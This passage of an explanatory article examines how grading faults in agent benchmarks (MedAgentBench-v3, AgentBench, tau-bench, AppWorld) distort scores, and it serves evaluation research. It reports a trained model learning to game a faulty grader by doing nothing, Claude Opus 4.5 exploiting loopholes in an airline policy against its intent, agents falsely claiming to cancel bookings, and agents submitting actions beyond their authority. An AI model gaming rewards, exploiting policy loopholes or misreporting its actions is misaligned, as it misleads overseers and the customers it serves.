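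The separate columns are an improvement because they show a difference between models that is mostly hidden in the overall scores. GPT-4o comes within three points of GPT-5.5 on the action tasks, but it fails 14 of the 45 tasks in which it should have taken no action, while GPT-5.5 fails three.

Another cause of Claude's low score was that the harness rejected 443 of its 554 responses for their format. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 93.7 percent of the original tasks when Chen, Qi and colleagues let it call tools in the usual way. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 91.3 percent and GPT-5.5 passed 89.4 percent.

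The table's "action" label is misleading, however. Of the 463 action tasks, 180 only ask for information, such as a patient's age or average blood glucose. The 463 also include all 30 potassium tasks, although Ghafouri counted only three tasks in the original 300 that require any medication order. The label seems to mean only that an agent that does nothing fails the task. Because the column combines looking things up with placing orders, it doesn't measure how often a model orders the right thing.

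This weakens one of Mantravadi and colleagues' main conclusions from the table, that most of the leading models are better at holding back than at acting. Part of the gap could come from lookups that a model gets wrong or a grader misjudges.

### Faults that remain after the repair

The described repairs can't fully explain the fall in the do-nothing agent's pass rate. The agent passed 250 of the original 600 tasks. The repaired set has 508 tasks, and even if the agent had passed all 92 that were removed, it should still pass 158, or 31 percent. Mantravadi and colleagues report 45 passes, or 8.9 percent. Unless one of the counts is wrong, the verdict must have changed on at least 113 of the remaining tasks. Better instructions can't have changed it, because this agent reads nothing, and the date error affected only four tasks. Perhaps the new graders reject empty lists that the old ones accepted,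 but the paper describes no such change. Anyone who uses the set should rerun the do-nothing agent before relying on the 8.9 percent figure.

The published scores may also still reflect the date error. With the date fixed, four of the 30 CT tasks should no longer require action, but the results by task type still list all 30 as action tasks. Four of the six models score 87 percent on them, or 26 out of 30. It looks as if these models correctly declined to order four scans and the grader failed them for it. GPT-4o scores 100 percent, and if the error is still there, it got that score by ordering four unnecessary scans.

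The heart-rate task is the clearest sign of a remaining fault. All six models score 0 percent on its 30 instances, even though the repaired instructions explain the required pair of values. The models can average readings, since five of the six score 100 percent on the task that averages blood glucose. The grader may still use a different format or averaging period from the one in the instructions. Leaving out these 30 instances would raise GPT-5.5's action score from 77.3 to about 83 percent.

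The results for magnesium orders are nearly as bad. GPT-4o passes three of the 14 action tasks, and the other models pass none. Almost every run therefore still fails in two of the three task types that received new instructions.

A known correct run that passes the grader would show that these tasks can be solved. Mantravadi and colleagues came close to testing this. They wrote a program that encodes the rules for each task type and used it to produce examples for 401 tasks. The grader passed 354 of them. For the other 47, either the program or the grader is wrong, and a breakdown by task type would show where to look.

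#### The naloxone tasks and the "undiscoverable" codes

In another of the new tasks, the agent checks whether a patient on opioids also has a prescription for naloxone, which reverses an overdose, and orders it if not. The paper's text reports that GPT-5.5, Gemini, Llama and Mistral all score 0 percent on these tasks, and uses this as evidence that models can't guess the required code. But its results table lists their scores as 100, 100, 10 and 55 percent.

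The table is more believable for the two strongest models. Its figures for GPT-5.5 across all task types add up to about 336 passes out of 463, or 73 percent. That is below the 77.3 percent reported for the model's action tasks, and a score of zero on naloxone would lower it further, to 68 percent. But the mismatch means the detailed table and the summary can't both be right.

The explanation for the supposed zero also has problems. Mantravadi and colleagues say that the naloxone order, task 8 in the new set, needs the code 306181000000106. But Chen, Qi and colleagues show that the grader requires this code for task 8 in the original set, which is an orthopaedic referral. Mantravadi and colleagues also describe task 5 in the new set as magnesium replacement, which is task 5 in the original set, whereas Chen and colleagues list the new task 5 under follow-up imaging. Most likely, someone matched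 tasks from the two sets by number.

The referral code also undermines the claim that an agent can't discover such codes. Mantravadi and colleagues list the orthopaedic referral among the tasks that need an exact code the context doesn't reveal. Yet all six models pass it in 87 to 100 percent of cases, and the paper suggests that the models remember the code from their training data. A simpler explanation is that the original task gives the agent the code in the prompt, along with the instruction. This would also explain why Mistral Large passes this task even though it fails half of the benchmark.

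They have a stronger case on naloxone. Chen and colleagues print an example context that names the drug, a 4 mg nasal spray, but gives no code for it. If the grader accepts only one particular code, that is another undocumented requirement, and the fix is to put the code in the instructions.

#### The success message

The repair also keeps a weakness examined in a third audit, *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026). The audit found that the original grader counts a POST only if the transcript contains the harness's message accepting it. Since the harness never carries out a POST, that message doesn't show that an order exists. The grader grades 60 of the 150 original action tasks from the transcript alone. For the other 90, it also queries the patient's records, but it doesn't check whether the order is there.

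The designers disclosed this in their paper, but Bellibatlu and colleagues object that nothing the agent reads mentions it. They reported the problem to the maintainers in September 2026. The training examples for v3 still contain the acceptance message.

### Training against a faulty grader

A grader that rewards inaction distorts a leaderboard, but it does more damage when its grades are used to train a model. Mantravadi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, a method in which the model attempts each task several times and learns to favour the attempts that score above the group's average. Within 200 training steps on the unrepaired tasks, the model learned to exploit the grader by taking no action. Its pass rate on tasks that required action fell to zero.

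The training method explains this outcome. When a patient needs no order, attempts that order nothing pass and attempts that order something fail, so the model learns not to place orders. When a patient does need an order, a weak model gets every attempt wrong. Those attempts all receive the same score, so none is above average, and the model learns only from the tasks where inaction is correct.

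Mantravadi and colleagues designed a reward to prevent this. A pass earns 1.0, and an order of the right type and structure earns 0.10 or 0.25 even if its details are wrong. The reward subtracts 0.15 for an unneeded order and 0.20 for finishing without using any tool. But these penalties can't make up for a badly balanced set of tasks. A do-nothing agent would still average about +0.22 per task if it passed 41.7 percent of them, compared with −0.11 if it passed 8.9 percent. It could also avoid the 0.20 penalty by making one pointless search before finishing.

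They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 401 of the repaired tasks and tested it on the other 107. Its pass rate rose only from 16.6 to 18.2 percent. It passed 71 percent of its attempts at the CT tasks, which all carry the action label, so it had not gone back to doing nothing. A second copy that learned from the program's correct examples reached 34.1 percent.

Mantravadi and colleagues attribute the whole gap between the two copies to codes the model couldn't guess and to task types on which it never succeeded. The second cause is well supported, because the untrained model never passed ten of the 19 task types tested and so had no successful attempts at them to learn from. The evidence on codes is thin. They say that training made the model forget the naloxone code, but the drop from 20.8 to 16.7 percent is a change from five passes to four in 24 attempts (six tasks with four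 attempts each). They also say that a naloxone order of the right type with a wrong code drew a penalty of 0.15, but under their own scheme it should have earned partial credit.

The tool interface that Mantravadi and colleagues used for training may also be faulty. GPT-5.5 produced a passing run on only about 16 percent of the training tasks through that interface, although it passed 78.7 percent of the full set on the original harness. They conclude that their interface is a harder test of tool use, but GPT-5.5 reached its 89.4 percent on the original tasks through ordinary tool calls, in the harness that Chen, Qi and colleagues built. A fault in the training interface, or in how it passes runs to the grader, would better explain the 16 percent. It would also have held back both copies of the small model.

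## AgentBench: counting invalid actions and exhausted turns as failures

An agent can fail before the grader looks at any of its work, because the harness rejects an output or stops the run. MedAgentBench's harness handles such runs with a framework taken from AgentBench, an older benchmark that records how each run ended. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, tested 27 language models in eight environments, including a Linux terminal, a database, a card game and a simulated house. They sorted the runs into five categories:

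- **Completed:** the agent finished as instructed, whether or not its result was right.
- **Invalid format:** the agent's output did not follow the required format.
- **Invalid action:** the format was right, but the action was not allowed or had wrong parameters.
- **Task limit exceeded:** the agent used up its rounds or kept repeating itself.
- **Context limit exceeded:** the conversation grew longer than the model could read. This happened only with two early OpenAI models.

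The table gives the percentage of runs in each category, across all the models. The strongest model was GPT-4, so the figures are out of date.

| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Task limit | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux terminal | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
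| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Household tasks | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

The models' average success rates were similar in the three environments, at 10.8 percent in the terminal and 13.0 percent in both the database and the house, but they failed for different reasons. In the terminal, agents usually finished and got the answer wrong. In the database, more than half of the runs ended because the harness couldn't read the output. In the house, nearly every completed run seems to have succeeded, and most of the others ended on an action that the environment didn't offer. A single failure mark would hide most of these differences from a developer, who would need a different fix for each environment.

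### When the harness rejects the format

AgentBench's database tasks penalize some formatting mistakes more than SQL mistakes, which shows how arbitrary a format rule can be. To run a query, the agent must write the line "Action: Operation", a label the benchmark invented, and then put its SQL query in a code block. Under the prompt's rules, a response that matches none of the permitted patterns fails immediately, so leaving out the label ends the run. A syntax error in the SQL only uses up one round, because the harness returns the database's error message and the agent can try again. Liu and colleagues print a run in which Claude 2 reads such a message and tries to correct the column name that caused it.

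Even GPT-4 sometimes left out the required action. When asked to change a football team's capacity, it explained the SQL command for updating a record, gave a template with placeholder names and wrote that it would now execute the operation. Liu and colleagues suspect that models repeat patterns learned in training.

MedAgentBench reports a similar problem with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave invalid actions in 54 percent of cases, often because it wrapped a request in a code block. That format fails a run in MedAgentBench, but AgentBench's database prompt requires it for every query. If each of the invalid cases was a separate run, Gemini could have passed at most 46 percent of the tasks, however well it understood the records.

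The same harness rejected most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses on MedAgentBench-v3. Mantravadi and colleagues' results for each task type suggest that formatting caused many of the failures. Claude passed every task that asked for a patient's record number and 97 percent of the potassium tasks, but none of the tasks on patients' ages, blood pressure or average glucose, while GPT-5.5 passed all of those. A model that can find a patient and check a potassium level should be able to work out an age.

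Nobody can confirm this from the published counts, because rejections are counted by response and the score by task. Claude's score of 27.6 percent also means it passed 140 of 508 tasks, but the harness accepted only 111 of its 554 responses. If a run needs at least one accepted response to pass, those 554 responses can't cover the whole test. Reporting how many runs ended in a rejection would have avoided the problem.

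An interface can also change the score of a model that handles the original format well. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7 percent on the original harness but only about 16 percent through Mantravadi and colleagues' training interface. The second score covers only the 401 tasks in the training set, out of 508 in total, but this can't explain the gap. GPT-5.5 passed about 400 tasks on the original harness, so even if it passed all 107 tasks outside the training set, it passed at least 293 of the 401, or 73 percent.

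### Whether a malformed request should count as a failure

The argument for strict counting is that a malformed request fails in production too. The prompt specifies the format, and following instructions is part of an agent's job. Liu and colleagues found that invalid formats and actions ended 10.6 percent of runs by commercial models and 24.0 percent of runs by the generally weaker open models, so these errors partly reflect ability.

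A lenient harness can also run text that the agent didn't mean as a command, which is risky when the action writes to a database. A harness that ran any SQL it found would have sent GPT-4's template to the database. The placeholder names would probably have made that harmless, but an example with real names could have changed a record that the agent was only discussing.

The argument against counting invalid actions as failures is that the required format may exist only in the benchmark. Mantravadi and colleagues raise this objection to MedAgentBench, which makes agents write HTTP requests as plain text although modern models learn to call tools through named functions. Deployed systems can also be more forgiving. H Company's *handling failures*, a guide for customers who run its agents, describes an error that appears only after every attempt at an answer has failed to match the required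 format. The company advises customers to simplify the format or loosen the required fields.

Counting an invalid action as a failure is easier to defend when the error is in the contents of the request than when it is in the formatting around it. A real medical server would reject an order that names no patient. A code block around an otherwise valid order causes trouble only for the program that extracts the request from the model's text, and that program is part of the benchmark.

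One remedy is to use native tool calls, in which the model returns a function's name and arguments as structured data. In October 2025, THUDM's *AgentBench*, the benchmark's public code repository, introduced a version with native calls that covers five of the eight environments. Agents no longer need to write action labels and code blocks in this version, but they can still supply a wrong argument. Native calls also need careful setup, because model families write them differently. Mantravadi and colleagues describe their training interface as the standard way to call tools, but it is the one on which GPT-5.5 did so badly. A convention that suits the small Qwen model they trained may not suit GPT-5.5.

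Another remedy is to return an error message and let the agent try again. MASEval's *exception handling*, a page of documentation for an agent-evaluation library, gives an example in which a search tool receives text where it expects a whole number. The error message names the faulty argument and suggests a valid value. The message should explain only the interface, since including the fact that a patient didn't need potassium, for example, would reveal the answer. Each retry should also use up a round, or a weak agent could keep guessing without limit.

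An agent can still complete a task after an invalid action, as GPT-4 did in one of AgentBench's household tasks. It couldn't find a bar of soap and declared the task failed, which wasn't one of the permitted actions. The environment replied "Nothing happens." GPT-4 then searched the countertop, found the soap, cleaned it and put it back. A harness that stopped at the first invalid action would have failed this run.

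Retries don't help every model. Agents had five chances in the card game to produce a legal move in the right format, but 38.5 percent of runs still ended with an invalid format. Liu and colleagues think the long and complicated rules confused some models.

The easiest remedy is to keep the strict score and report the invalid runs separately. If a share *s* of runs pass and a share *v* end on invalid outputs, a harness that accepted or repaired those outputs would give a score between *s* and *s* + *v*, assuming the other runs' results stayed the same. For the household tasks, that range is 13.0 to 77.1 percent, which is too wide to tell us much about the models' planning.

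Excluding the invalid runs would give a household success rate of 36 percent, but that estimate is sound only if those runs would otherwise have succeeded at the same rate as the others. Claude's results on MedAgentBench-v3 suggest that rejections can remove whole task types, so the remaining runs may not be representative. A benchmark can combine native calls with a limited number of retries, but it should report invalid outputs separately either way.

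### Round limits

The limit on an agent's actions has to suit the task. MedAgentBench allows eight rounds, the same as the default limit for AgentBench's terminal tasks. A potassium-ordering task in MedAgentBench takes four rounds, or six if the agent searches for each of its two orders after sending it. AgentBench's knowledge graph tasks, which use a large network of linked facts, allow 15 actions for questions that need at least five tool calls. The tasks in PhysicianBench need 27 tool calls on average, so a limit of eight single-call rounds would make a typical task impossible.

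Round limits control costs and stop agents that are stuck. In the same soap task, GPT-3.5 Turbo tried to examine a second cabinet, but the environment kept describing the first. The agent apologised, opened and closed the first cabinet, and tried again, repeating this until the run ended. More rounds would probably not have helped. An agent that ran out of rounds one step from the answer would have received the same mark, because AgentBench puts repetition and exhausted rounds into one category.

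Liu and colleagues take the large number of runs in this category as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making, but the turn limits may also have been too low. They estimate that an average problem takes eight turns in the terminal and 15 in the knowledge graph, which are exactly the limits. If the estimates are right, agents can't solve problems that need more turns than average. More likely, the researchers used the limits as their estimates, in which case the figures don't show how many spare turns the agents had.

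The harness may also have caused some of the repetition. It sent the model only the most recent messages that fit into about 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words), plus a note that it had left out earlier ones. An agent on a long search could therefore lose the record of which cabinets it had already opened.

A round limit can fail an agent that has already completed its task. In the terminal tasks, the checks run only after the agent announces that it is done, and an agent that exceeds the limit fails. For example, an agent asked to make a set of files read-only could do so correctly, spend its remaining rounds inspecting the files, and fail without any check of the end state. The harness could run the checks at the cut-off and report the runs that pass separately as correct but unfinished.

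The share of runs that hit the limit sets a ceiling on what a higher limit could add. In the terminal it could raise the success rate by at most 23.9 percentage points, and in the database by about eight. To measure the actual effect, researchers can run each task once under a generous limit and record the round in which the agent finished. The success rate under any lower limit *L* is then

$$S(L) = \frac{\text{runs that pass and finish within } L \text{ rounds}}{\text{all runs}}.$$

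In an invented example, an agent passes 60 of 100 runs within eight rounds, another 12 by round 15 and three more by round 30. It would score 60 percent with a limit of eight rounds, 72 percent with 15 and 75 percent with 30. Researchers can calculate all three scores from one set of runs only if the agent doesn't know the limit. AgentBench's knowledge-graph prompt includes the limit, and an agent that knows it has few rounds may skip checks or answer early, so researchers would need separate runs for each limit.

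When an agent exhausts its budget, H Company advises customers to raise the budget or give the agent a more focused task. A benchmark has to fix the limit to compare models on equal terms, but it can also report how the score changes with the limit.

### Faults outside the agent

Some runs fail because a server crashes or the grader contains a bug. AgentBench's code has a status for errors in the task itself, in addition to the categories in the paper. MASEval goes further and distinguishes errors by the agent, the environment and the user from time-outs, failed set-ups and failed evaluations.

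Grader faults need their own category because they can look exactly like agent failures. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking and healthcare. The agent has to produce the right records and follow the required procedure, such as telling a customer that the bank needs written confirmation of a disputed payment. Fixed rules check permissions and the order of events, and a language model judges what the agent told the customer.

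Each CXBench task lists its fixed rules by identifier, and a run must satisfy all of them. If an identifier is misspelled, the grader raises a grading error, which counts as a fault in the benchmark rather than the agent. Treating the unknown rule as violated would fail every agent on every run and make the task look hard, while skipping it could let agents pass after violating the intended rule. Yu and colleagues also reject tasks with unsupported identifiers when they build the task set.

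This safeguard can't detect a valid rule that doesn't fit the test. Normally, the agent drafts an action and the harness submits it after the customer confirms the details. If the agent tries to submit the action itself, the harness blocks the attempt and a rule marks the run as failed. Strict counting makes sense here because the agent has exceeded its authority.

In one experiment, however, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the submission tools but at first kept the rules against using them. Fully successful runs fell from 25 out of 120 to one. When they removed the checks on submission and regraded the same runs, 22 passed, so almost the whole drop came from penalising the agent for using tools it had been given.

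The benchmark's main result also depends on how it counts failures. Across seven models, 582 of 840 runs reached the right outcome, but only 116 of those also passed the procedure checks. Of the 466 that failed the checks, the model judge alone rejected 329, the fixed rules alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. The judge agreed with an expert on 88 percent of 120 runs, but the team had used those runs to refine the judge. In 47 of the 466 runs, agents broke an insurance rule that requires them to read a policy summary before checking the caller's authority. An agent can break this rule by skipping a step or by taking the steps in the wrong order, so the rule's result alone doesn't show which mistake occurred.

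Yu and colleagues repeated a run only after a network failure. If an agent exhausted its budget of messages or tool calls, the run stayed in the results. This rule prevents a team from rerunning bad results until they improve. But an agent can sometimes cause what looks like an outside fault, for example by sending so many requests that a server stops responding. Publishing the number of repeated runs for each model would help readers notice if one model had far more than the others.

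## τ-bench: comparing the final database with a reference

τ-bench judges customer-service agents mainly by the database they leave behind. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, released it in 2024. Yao and colleagues wrote 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set in an airline. In each task, a second language model plays the customer. It has private instructions, such as which booking to cancel and what reason to give, and reveals them over several messages. The agent sees only the conversation, a written company policy and a set of tools that read or change the database.

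Unlike MedAgentBench, τ-bench carries out the agent's writes, and every run starts from a fresh copy of a simulated database.

### How the grader compares two databases

The reference solution is a list of tool calls that would complete the task. When the conversation ends, the grader works through four steps:

1. It keeps the database as the agent left it.
2. It loads a fresh copy of the original database and runs the reference calls on that copy.
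3. It compares the two databases in full, and any difference fails the run.
4. If the agent also had to tell the customer something, it searches the agent's messages for each required string, such as a refund amount. A missing string fails the run.

Running the reference calls saves the task's author from writing out the records they produce. If a cancellation changes a booking's status and adds a refund, the same tool code makes both changes in each copy of the database. In some domains, the tools take new identifiers from a fixed pool, so new records can get matching identifiers and the task's author doesn't have to exempt those fields from the comparison. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) explain this pool to the model that writes their tasks.

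### One cancellation, six runs

In an invented example, a customer wants to cancel reservation ABC123, which she booked this morning for 200 dollars, and asks how much she will get back. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The reference solution is a single call that cancels the reservation, and the required string is "200".

```
cancel_reservation(reservation_id="ABC123")
```

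| What the agent does | Final database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking, cancels it and reports a refund of 200 dollars | Matches | Pass |
| Looks up all the customer's bookings first, then does the same | Matches | Pass |
| Cancels without looking up the booking, then reports 200 dollars | Matches | Pass |
| Reports a refund of 200 dollars but never cancels | Booking still active | Fail |
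| Cancels, reports 200 dollars and adds a 50-dollar voucher | Extra voucher | Fail |
| Cancels but reports a refund of 20 dollars | Matches | Fail |

Read calls don't change the database, so the agent can pass with any number of them, including none. The third run passes even though the agent had no information showing that the policy allowed the cancellation. The fifth run fails because the grader compares the whole database.

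The order of the agent's steps matters only if it changes the final database. An agent can cancel two bookings in either order and leave the same records. But suppose the customer wants two new bookings and the tools number them from a fixed pool. If the agent makes them in the opposite order from the reference, each booking gets the other's number. The databases then differ and the run fails, although the customer has both flights.

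This design also affects what researchers can learn from the scores. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' calls with the reference calls and found that deviations in write actions were the decisive predictors of failure. For three models, each additional deviation in the number of writes cut the odds of success by 55 to 92 percent on airline tasks and by 87 to 96 percent on retail tasks. The grader makes some of this effect inevitable, because an extra or missing write nearly always changes the database and an extra read never does. The finding still supports guarding write actions, but it doesn't show that careless reads are harmless to customers.

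### Why silence can pass

Suppose the customer booked ABC123 a month ago and meets none of the policy's conditions for cancelling. The agent should refuse, so the reference solution contains no write action. As in the refund example with the expired return period, an agent that never replies passes. So does an agent that falsely tells the customer it has cancelled the booking. The text search can't catch either agent, because a refusal has no fixed wording to search for.

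Zhu and colleagues measured the effect with an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks (19 tasks) and 6.0 percent of the retail tasks (about seven). An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35 percent of the airline tasks. The agent that returned empty responses did much better on airline tasks than on retail tasks because the airline set has many more requests that an agent should turn down.

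They also tested an agent that output all the data it could, to see whether it would include the required strings by chance. It passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks. That is only one more airline task and about four more retail tasks than a silent agent passed, so the database comparison prevents this strategy from working on most tasks. Outputting data can add a pass only on tasks where the agent should leave the database unchanged but must state a fact.

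One remedy would be to pair each request the agent should refuse with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. A silent agent would fail every pair, and the grader still wouldn't need to judge the wording of a refusal.

### A permitted flight change that the grader rejected

The grader can also reject a result that the reference's writer didn't foresee, as it did when Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. This happened in τ²-bench, a 2025 successor to τ-bench that kept the airline domain.

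A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later. The policy barred agents from modifying basic economy flights, so the correct response in the benchmark was to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* shows the model's reasoning, in which it noticed another sentence in the policy: "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." Tickets in the higher cabins allowed flight changes, so the agent could upgrade the booking to economy, with the customer paying the difference, and then move the flights. The written policy permitted both steps, but each changed the database, which the reference solution left unchanged.

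Anthropic also saw the model use a second method, cancelling the booking and making a new one for the dates the customer wanted. The model reasoned that this was not a modification.

Whether the grader was wrong depends on whether the policy should be read literally or as its author probably intended. Anthropic's announcement calls the upgrade route legitimate. Anthropic's system card, a longer report on the model's tests, calls both routes loopholes and says the policy was designed to prevent that outcome. An airline might well agree with the system card. But the agent had only the written policy, so it's hard to call its run a failure to follow instructions.

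Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy included an explicit statement that it was intended to prevent any path to a modification. That wording also makes the reference correct, since refusal becomes the only permitted outcome. Adding the upgrade route to the reference would be harder because the customer could end up in economy or business, or drop back to basic economy after the flight change, and each choice produces a different final database.

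Anthropic corrected the airline tasks to account for these loopholes and several other faults in setup and grading, then compared three of its models on the original and corrected versions.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The faults hid a ten-point difference between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. They also made Sonnet 4.5 look seven points better than Opus 4.1, although the two score about the same on the corrected tasks. The table doesn't show how much the loopholes alone lowered scores, because Anthropic made all its corrections together. The company submitted the corrections to the benchmark's maintainers and advised against using the original airline section to compare models.

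### Separating agent errors from answer-key errors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the records of 13 models' runs on the original 50 airline tasks to find out how many failures the benchmark caused. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5 percent of the time and tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. The second pattern suggests a bad answer key, because a more capable agent shouldn't do worse on a sound task.

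They then wrote a procedure for two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to apply to each run:

1. If the benchmark passed the run, stop.
2. If the agent clearly broke the written policy, blame the agent.
3. If the agent ignored a core part of the customer's request, and ambiguity doesn't explain it, blame the agent.
4. Otherwise, look for a fault in the task. The answer key may contradict the policy or the data that the tools returned, or it may insist on one reading of an ambiguous request.
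5. Blame the benchmark only if such a fault best explains the failure.

By these rules, the Opus 4.5 flight change would count as the benchmark's fault, because the answer key was stricter than the written policy.

The researchers checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50.

| Kind of fault | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | Five forbidden cancellations, one forbidden change of destination, three certificates issued without the required change or cancellation |
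| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | No stated payment method; no stated reservation to cancel |
| Database or grading error | 8 | A passenger's name or date of birth that doesn't match; a trip whose date has passed; a data-type error that fails correct actions |

In the first group, an agent that follows the policy fails and one that breaks it in the expected way passes.

In three of the ambiguous tasks, the simulated customer caused the error by booking a new flight, confusing the direction of travel, or cancelling instead of asking for a certificate. The database comparison doesn't show whether the agent or the customer caused an error. Correcting the tasks doesn't remove this problem. On a corrected set of retail tasks, Keren and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 passed 92 percent when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer but 69 percent when a second copy of GPT-5.2 did.

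Kirgis and colleagues report that removing the 25 faulty tasks, half of the total, raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. These figures imply an average of about 1.6 percent on the removed tasks. One would expect a score that low if the answer keys were wrong. But the researchers started their search from tasks that nearly every agent failed, which could also include sound but very hard tasks, so the conclusion that the removed tasks were faulty depends on the manual check.

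An earlier audit of the same tasks by Cuadron's team at Amazon gives good independent support for the manual check. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that audit only after finishing their own. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, including 20 that both flagged. The language models were less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that the manual check had cleared, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including nine that the manual check had cleared. Relying on either model alone would have excused many real mistakes by agents.

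The procedure examines only failed runs, so it can find false fails but not false passes. False passes matter here because the do-nothing agent passes 19 of the original tasks. It behaves the same way every time, so its pass^5 on those original tasks would be 38 percent, well above the 13 models' average of 20.8 percent. If none of the 19 were among the 25 tasks removed, it would score 76 percent on the rest. The real figure may be much lower, but anyone using the cleaned set should measure it first.

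In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

### Screening new tasks for contradictions

Auditors found these faults after researchers had been using the benchmark for more than a year. Keren and colleagues try to catch such faults while creating tasks. Their method, TASTE, generates harder tasks for the τ-bench domains. It first chooses a sequence of tool calls, and a language model then invents a customer and database records to fit them. This order gives more varied tasks but also makes contradictions likely, because the expected actions are chosen before there is any reason to take them.

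Simple rules first check that every call has its arguments, that the records it refers to exist, and that the whole sequence runs without an error. A language model then compares the task with the policy and the database. It rejects tasks that no competent agent could complete perfectly, for any of four main reasons:

- **The policy forbids an expected action.** For example, the reference swaps an item for a different type of product when the policy allows only swaps within a type.
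- **The database makes an action impossible.** The reference cancels an order that is no longer pending, or pays with a gift card that has too little money on it.
- **The customer asks for something else.** The instructions tell the customer to request one thing, and the expected calls do another.
- **A necessary step is missing.** The customer pays a bill, but the agent never sent the payment request that has to come first.

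The reviewer accepts tasks whose calls are in an awkward but workable order, because an agent can reorder them and still reach the right end state.

Finally, a verifier agent attempts the task. It receives the reference calls as hints, shuffled and with some arguments removed, so it has to get the missing details from the customer or the database. If it reaches the expected end state, the task is solvable.

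Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on existing tasks, using Amazon's corrections to decide which ones were faulty. They counted eight faulty tasks out of 50 in the airline domain and nine out of 86 in retail. The airline count is far below the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues found, partly because it covers τ²-bench, which already included some fixes, and leaves out minor corrections. The verifier accepted none of the faulty airline tasks. In retail, 97 percent of the tasks it accepted were valid, but it still accepted about two of the nine faulty ones. It also rejected 25 percent of the valid airline tasks and 17 percent of the valid retail tasks. These rejections are tolerable when generating new tasks, because a rejected task can always be replaced.

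The verifier can show that the expected end state is reachable, but not that it is the only acceptable one. The verifier's hints steer it towards the reference solution, so it would be unlikely to find an alternative like the upgrade route. Keren and colleagues examined the 15 new tasks that every tested agent failed and judged them all valid. That check could miss a task that accepts one good solution but rejects another.

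### What later releases corrected

Sierra has revised the benchmark twice. Barres, one of its developers, dates τ²-bench to June 2025 and τ³-bench to March 2026. According to Sierra's *tau2-bench* code repository, the first revision fixed errors in the code and added a telecom domain in which the customer can also use tools.

τ³-bench made more than 75 corrections to tasks in the airline, retail and banking domains. Sierra lists four kinds: it removed wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, fixed impossible constraints and told simulated customers or agents what to do in cases that the tasks had left open. Many of the changes came from Amazon's audit, and Sierra also credits several contributions from Anthropic. The maintainers now mark the original version as outdated. Researchers who want to keep using it can choose a reduced set instead, such as Princeton University's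 *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks.

None of the four kinds of correction addresses the problem of an agent that does nothing. The newer framework can also check an agent's actions and messages, but Keren and colleagues point out that for most tasks those checks don't count toward the main score. Such an agent would therefore probably still pass many of the tasks where the right answer is to refuse.

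## AppWorld: testing for required changes and unwanted ones

τ-bench accepts a single final database, so its grader can fail a good result that differs from the reference. AppWorld, which Trivedi, Khot and colleagues released in 2024, also carries out the agent's writes, but its grader tests what changed between the start and the end of the run. Some tests require a particular change, and others forbid changes that the task didn't call for.

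AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models, agents operate the apps through 457 APIs, and 101 database tables hold the records of about 100 invented people. The agent writes code in pieces, and the harness runs each piece and returns the output. The agent ends the run by calling a function that marks the task complete. The benchmark has 750 tasks, which take about ten API calls each on average.

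### Paying a roommate back

In an invented example, the user asks the agent to pay her roommate Maya back 18 dollars on Venmo. The agent makes the payment and then texts Maya to tell her, which nobody asked for. Simplified, its code looks like this:

```python
apis.venmo.create_transaction(receiver="maya@example.com", amount=18)
apis.phone.send_text_message(to="Maya", message="Just paid you back!")
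apis.supervisor.complete_task()
```

The grader compares the databases from before and after the run. It finds a new Venmo payment, changed balances, a new Venmo notification and a new text message. The changed balances and the notification result from the payment.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, describes the tests for a similar task, in which the agent requests money from coworkers after a dinner. They check the agent's answer, which tables changed, whether older requests are intact, and whether each new request matches an amount that somebody owes. Tests for Maya's payment could follow the same pattern, with a count added:

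| Test | Payment only | Payment and text | Payment sent twice | Nothing done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the permitted Venmo tables changed | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Older payments are intact | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
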